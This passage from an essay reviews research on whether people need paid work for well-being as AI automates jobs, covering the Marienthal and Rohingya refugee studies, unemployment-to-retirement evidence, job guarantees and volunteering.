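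Games are a fairly good answer to the severance problem, because a chess player's moves decide the game. They are a much weaker answer on agency, because nobody outside the game needs it to be won. Danaher replies that there are many kinds of good life, and that people may even have a duty to leave work to machines. If self-driving cars are safer, for example, someone who insists on driving puts others at risk. The same argument limits the freedom to work for its own sake that Korinek and Juelfs want to preserve. It applies to volunteer surgeons, who would harm patients by being worse than a machine, but not to volunteer potters.

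Marinescu is more hopeful about agency. The hero of *Perfect Days* helps a child in a park without thanks from the mother, and people could still do things like that after paid work ends. Some help also depends on who gives it, since a machine can't replace an old friend at a hospital bedside. To support her view that meaning comes from a person's attitude, Marinescu also cites Albert Camus's Sisyphus, who is content to push a boulder up a hill for ever. Few people could manage that, and it would be unwise to plan a society around those who can.

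### Lighter work for everyone

David Spencer, an economist at the University of Leeds, objects both to economists who want to save work and to writers who want to abolish it. In *Rethinking the economics of AI* (2026), he argues that prominent economists once treated work as a burden but, now that AI threatens jobs, treat it as good for people and neglect the harm it can do. He criticises Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee for seeing benefits even in Amazon warehouse jobs, and Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson for ignoring the case for shorter hours. All four reject a basic income because it provides money without work.

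Post-work writers such as Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams call for full automation and a basic income because they regard most work under capitalism as meaningless. Spencer's *Envisioning the Future of Work* (2026) considers this a mistake, since many workers say their work has meaning. But Spencer doesn't fully trust such reports, because a worker may call a bad job satisfying when she is comparing it with unemployment.

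Korinek and Juelfs avoid both mistakes, since α can be positive or negative and varies from person to person, but they mostly take α as given. Spencer argues that what people get out of work depends on how employers organise it and who controls the technology. He proposes "lighter work", which means using machines to remove drudgery, shorten hours and make the remaining jobs more rewarding. He thinks workers would need more power to bring this about, through unions, representation in company decision-making as in Germany, and eventually ownership of firms. He is open to including a basic income, and admits that governments are unlikely to adopt his ideas soon.

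Korinek and Juelfs's model offers some support for shorter hours, because the non-monetary benefits of work, which they call amenities, have diminishing returns. In the logarithmic example, a person with an α of 2 who works half the time gets nearly 60% of these benefits from the first half of those hours. Sharing the remaining work among many people would therefore preserve more of the benefits than leaving it to the most productive few, though it would reduce output.

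Lighter work is easiest to achieve while employers still need people. If machines could do essentially everything, a bakery owned by its workers would have to compete with one that had no workers. The worker-owners could keep their jobs only if they accepted very low pay, found customers who would pay extra for bread made by humans, or persuaded the government to subsidise them.

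## The case for keeping paid work, and evidence from people without it

A government that subsidised a bakery to preserve its jobs would need a reason not to give the bakers the same money without requiring them to work. Some leading labour economists think there is one. Daniel Susskind's *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* quotes Daron Acemoglu as saying that "good jobs, not redistribution" give people purpose, and David Autor as calling idleness "a terrible thing".

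### What a job provides besides pay

The classic version of this argument comes from Marie Jahoda, a social psychologist who helped study the Austrian village of Marienthal after its mill closed in the Great Depression. By 1932, three-quarters of the families had no one in work. They had plenty of free time, yet they borrowed fewer library books, left political parties and stopped going to cultural events, and the men walked more slowly in the street. Jahoda later argued that people take jobs for the pay but also get five things they weren't looking for: time structure, social contact, status, regular activity and a collective purpose.

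A job supplies all of these together, even to people who would never arrange them for themselves. Marinescu found this incentive missing from the search for *ikigai*.

David Fryer replied that Jahoda had underrated money. He argued that most of the harm of unemployment comes from lost income, because people under financial strain can't plan ahead or control their own lives. If he is right, a secure basic income would prevent far more of that harm than Jahoda's account implies.

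Both theories seem to be partly right. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review from the AI company Google DeepMind, describes an Australian survey that tested them on unemployed people. Financial strain was the best predictor of poor well-being. Status, time structure and collective purpose also mattered, but social contact and regular activity didn't. The survey measured people at only one point in time, so some may have lost their daily routine because they were already distressed.

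The most alarming evidence on job loss is about deaths. In *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation*, Browning and Heinesen (2011) used Danish records to follow 33,070 men who lost their jobs when their workplaces closed between 1986 and 2002, and compared them with similar men whose workplaces stayed open. A closure affects healthy and sick workers alike, so poor health is unlikely to explain why these men lost their jobs.

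According to Chan and colleagues, the published version of Browning and Heinesen's study found that mortality was 79% higher in the year of job loss and 11% higher twenty years later. The 2011 version gives an increase of 84% in the year of job loss and an average increase of 10% from the first year to the twentieth. The average over the first ten years was 17%, so it must have been below 10% over the second ten. Browning and Heinesen found more deaths from circulatory disease, suicide, traffic accidents and alcohol, but not from cancer.

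These men had all worked full-time for several years with almost no unemployment, so they probably had more to lose than most. They also lost earnings. Denmark's welfare state would have softened that loss but not removed it, and the study can't show how much of the harm fully replacing their wages would have prevented. Another study in the review found that plant closures increased depression almost four times as much in the United States as in Europe. That fits Fryer's view, although Americans and Europeans also differ in their attitudes to work.

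### An experiment with work and cash

To separate the effect of a job from the effect of its pay, researchers need to give some people a job and others the same money without one. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) did this with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who could not legally take formal jobs. Only 11% had worked in the previous month.

A lottery divided the participants into three groups for eight weeks. One group worked about three days a week and earned an average of 450 taka ($5.30) a week. They walked around their part of the camp four times a day and recorded what their neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours in all. A second group got the same 450 taka just for answering a short weekly survey, and a third got 50 taka for the survey. The larger sum was enough to at least double a refugee's weekly consumption.

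Hussam and colleagues combined seven measures, including depression, stress, life satisfaction and self-worth, into one index. Compared with the 50-taka group, work raised the index by 0.21 units, while cash alone raised it by 0.06, which was not statistically significant. Life satisfaction, however, rose clearly in both the work and cash groups. This fits Stevenson's view that income mainly improves people's judgement of their lives.

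The workers seemed to know that the job was good for them. After the eight weeks, about 70% were willing to work another week without pay. About 55% would do so even if it meant passing up an easy survey that paid about $2.50, roughly the average refugee's savings.

Jahoda's list explains only part of this result. Workers who got a calendar of their shifts did no better than those who learned their schedule week by week, and the job made little difference to how many people they talked to. The clearest change was in how valuable people felt to their families. Men ranked themselves higher when they worked and, if anything, lower when they received only cash, while women ranked themselves higher in both cases. The men may have seen the cash as a handout because their community expects men to provide.

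This is the best evidence in the debate that work can help people in ways that the same money doesn't. But it comes from a very unusual place, and Hussam and colleagues warn against applying the numbers elsewhere. The job was light, the employer was lenient, and the alternative was often sitting idle in a camp. The job also took only seven or eight hours a week, half of what Keynes proposed, so even if people do need paid work, they may not need much of it.

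### Winners, retirees and mothers

Chan and colleagues looked for groups who already live without paid work, or could afford to. They chose studies by judgement rather than a fixed protocol, and left out trials of basic income, partly because most participants keep working and could not afford to stop. Nearly everyone they discuss lives in a society built around work, but the comparisons are still useful because each group lacks something different.

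Lottery winners get their money by chance, so researchers can separate the effects of wealth from the traits that help people become wealthy. In several American and Swedish studies, 85 to 89% of winners kept working. Many of the prizes were too small to retire on, and the average in the Swedish study was just under $400,000. But in one American study, the winners who kept working had won an average of $5.2 million.

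That counts against Korinek and Juelfs's suspicion that most workers would give up their jobs for less than their wage. The winners did work less, mostly by taking unpaid leave or shorter hours, which suggests that many people like having a job but would prefer not to work full-time. Their choice doesn't prove that work was good for them, though, because they already had their jobs, their friends also worked, and they would have had to explain why they left.

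Unemployed people who reach retirement provide a closer test of how other people's expectations affect well-being. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, followed Germans from working life into retirement between 1984 and 2009. People who retired from a job were on average about as satisfied as before. The long-term unemployed became much more satisfied, although they gained no free time and their income hardly changed. A summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014) puts their gain at about 0.3 points out of 10, twice what newlyweds gain.

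Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) attribute the gain in well-being when unemployed people retire to the norm to work, the social expectation that an able adult should have a job. In their model, people get well-being partly from goods and leisure and partly from meeting society's expectations of someone in their position. An unemployed man of 62 doesn't meet the expectation for his age group. Once he retires, the expectation changes and he meets it without doing anything. They found a larger gain for men than for women, as one would expect if the norm weighs more heavily on men.

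Retirement changes the norm, but it also ends job applications and rejections. According to the summary quoted by Marginal Revolution, hope keeps the unemployed unhappy. A pension may also feel more secure than a benefit of the same size. The norm is a plausible explanation, but the data can't fully separate it from relief at no longer having to look for work.

Retirees aren't expected to work, yet they don't all do equally well. Between 20 and 30% say they were forced to retire, for instance by illness, a layoff or the need to care for someone. They report worse physical and mental health than people who chose to retire, even after researchers adjust for earlier differences in health and income. This suggests that choice matters in itself. But the adjustments may not fully account for the illnesses that ended some careers, and unhappy people may be more likely to say they were forced to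 retire.

Similarly, one study of mothers found that their well-being depended less on whether they had a job than on whether their situation matched their wishes. Mothers who stayed at home but wanted to work did worse than any other group, including those who worked for the money and would rather have been at home. But the causation could also run the other way, since a mother who is unhappy for other reasons may start wishing for a different life.

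### Why retirees do better than the unemployed

These results explain much of the retiree puzzle. Most retirees chose to stop working, and nobody expects them to have a job. Many also replace what their jobs gave them with volunteering, hobbies or looking after grandchildren. Unemployed people have time for these activities too, but they didn't choose to have it, and others expect them to spend it looking for work.

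No single explanation fits all the evidence. Unemployed people become more satisfied when they retire even though their daily routine stays the same, so new activities can't explain the gain. Choice can't easily explain it either, since Hetschko and colleagues found a larger gain among people who retired because of outside circumstances. But the norm of working can't explain why forced retirees do worse than willing ones, because it no longer applies to either group.

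The answer also depends on how well-being is measured. In the German research that Hetschko and colleagues build on, unemployed people felt about as good over the day as employed people but were much less satisfied with their lives. They felt sadder than workers during similar activities but spent more of the day on things they enjoyed. Retirees lose a little purpose on average, according to Chan and colleagues, but people leaving physically hard jobs often gain purpose, much like the lower-income workers Stevenson mentions. There is also good evidence that retiring early speeds up the decline of memory and other mental abilities.

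### Losing work alone and losing it together

If the norm to work causes much of the harm of unemployment, AI may hurt people most while it replaces only some workers. Some evidence supports this. In Britain, the gap in well-being between people with and without jobs is smaller in regions with more unemployment, and researchers have found similar patterns in Australia, South Africa and Germany. Another study measured the norm by each region's support for cutting unemployment benefits in a referendum. Unemployment reduced well-being less in regions where fewer people supported the cuts.

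But the gap can also shrink for other reasons. High unemployment can make people with jobs feel insecure, so their well-being may fall toward that of the unemployed. In a slump, more of the unemployed are people who would normally find work easily, and they may cope better. Browning and Heinesen found that job loss raised mortality more where local unemployment was high. High unemployment may reduce the shame of losing a job, but it also makes another one harder to find.

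Hardly anyone in Marienthal had a job in 1932, and people became apathetic even though joblessness was normal. It was also normal in the refugee camps, yet a few hours of work a week clearly helped. These cases make it doubtful that the harm would disappear as soon as everyone was out of work. But both communities were very poor and had formed their expectations when people still worked, so they are weak evidence about a rich society that has had a generation to adjust.

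Chan and colleagues expect the work norm to persist in the near term, but norms can change over a longer period. *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* cites ancient Thebes, which barred men from office unless they had kept out of trade for ten years. Those men, however, had politics to occupy them and other people to do the work. Predicting life after a general end of work from regions with somewhat more unemployment is still a large extrapolation.

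### Guaranteed jobs, public jobs and volunteering

One way to protect people during that period is a job guarantee, a public promise of a paid job to anyone who wants one. Austria tried this from 2020 to 2024 in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. It offered a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months. Some got subsidised jobs with ordinary employers, but most worked for a new social enterprise that did gardening, carpentry, childcare and similar work for the area. Participants could turn the job down without losing their benefits, but everyone who was offered one accepted.

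Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, divided the first 62 participants by lottery into two groups, one of which started four months later. While the second group was still waiting, the first scored 0.73 for well-being on a scale from 0 to 1, and the second scored 0.58. The first group was also more active and felt more recognised by others. The groups did not differ significantly in depression, anxiety or social status, but only about 20 people in each answered the survey, so the comparison could easily have missed moderate effects.

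Status may have improved before the work began. The people still waiting rated their own status higher than long-term unemployed people in similar towns, perhaps because they could say they had a job lined up. This result is tentative because only about a third of the people contacted in those towns responded. A year later, participants still reported higher status and more improvement in well-being than people in the other towns.

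The jobs also raised participants' incomes by about €390 a month, from €888 to €1,280, so the Austrian experiment can't show whether the work or the money made people feel better. It needed a group that got only the cash, as the refugee-camp experiment had. Kasy and Lehner show that the programme was affordable. Until the end of 2022, it cost the authorities about €388 more per participant each month than they spent on comparable people elsewhere, almost exactly what participants gained in income. Any benefit from the work itself therefore cost the government very little beyond that added income.

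If machines could do everything, such jobs would have the same problem as the baker whose bread nobody needs. Of the projects in Austria, renovating furniture would lose much of its purpose, while helping elderly neighbours would probably keep its purpose for longer.

The Gulf states have offered public jobs to citizens on a much larger scale. In 2001, most of these states employed over 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed about 90%. Public employees in Arab countries report being happier and more satisfied than private-sector employees. But their jobs have been more secure and better paid, with lighter workloads, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of having a job at all.

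The experience of oil-rich states shows the risks of depending on the government for income. Many young citizens stayed unemployed while they waited for a government job. After oil prices fell in 2014, the states could no longer afford to be so generous, and when people objected to subsidy cuts, the authorities often responded with repression. Citizens who live on state support have little bargaining power if the government decides to reduce it. People living on a basic income would face the same danger, and it would be greater if the state no longer needed their labour or taxes.

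Volunteering involves less dependence and can start small. Among older people, Chan and colleagues report benefits for life satisfaction, purpose and health from as little as one hour a week, with smaller gains beyond two hours. People benefit more when they feel appreciated. As in the Japanese *ikigai* survey, though, people who are already doing well may be more likely to volunteer. It is also unclear whether two hours a week would be enough for a 25-year-old who has never had a career and has no family to look after.

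The right mixture depends on how much people get from work, which varies widely. Susskind reports that only 25% of people surveyed in 17 rich countries mentioned their job or career when asked what gives their lives meaning, although it was among the three most common answers in 12 of those countries. Almost 40% of British workers think their job makes no meaningful contribution to the world. Susskind concludes that work can be enough to give a person meaning but isn't necessary for it. A voluntary job guarantee alongside a basic income would let people choose whether to work, but those who leave work may still face disapproval as long as the norm to work survives.
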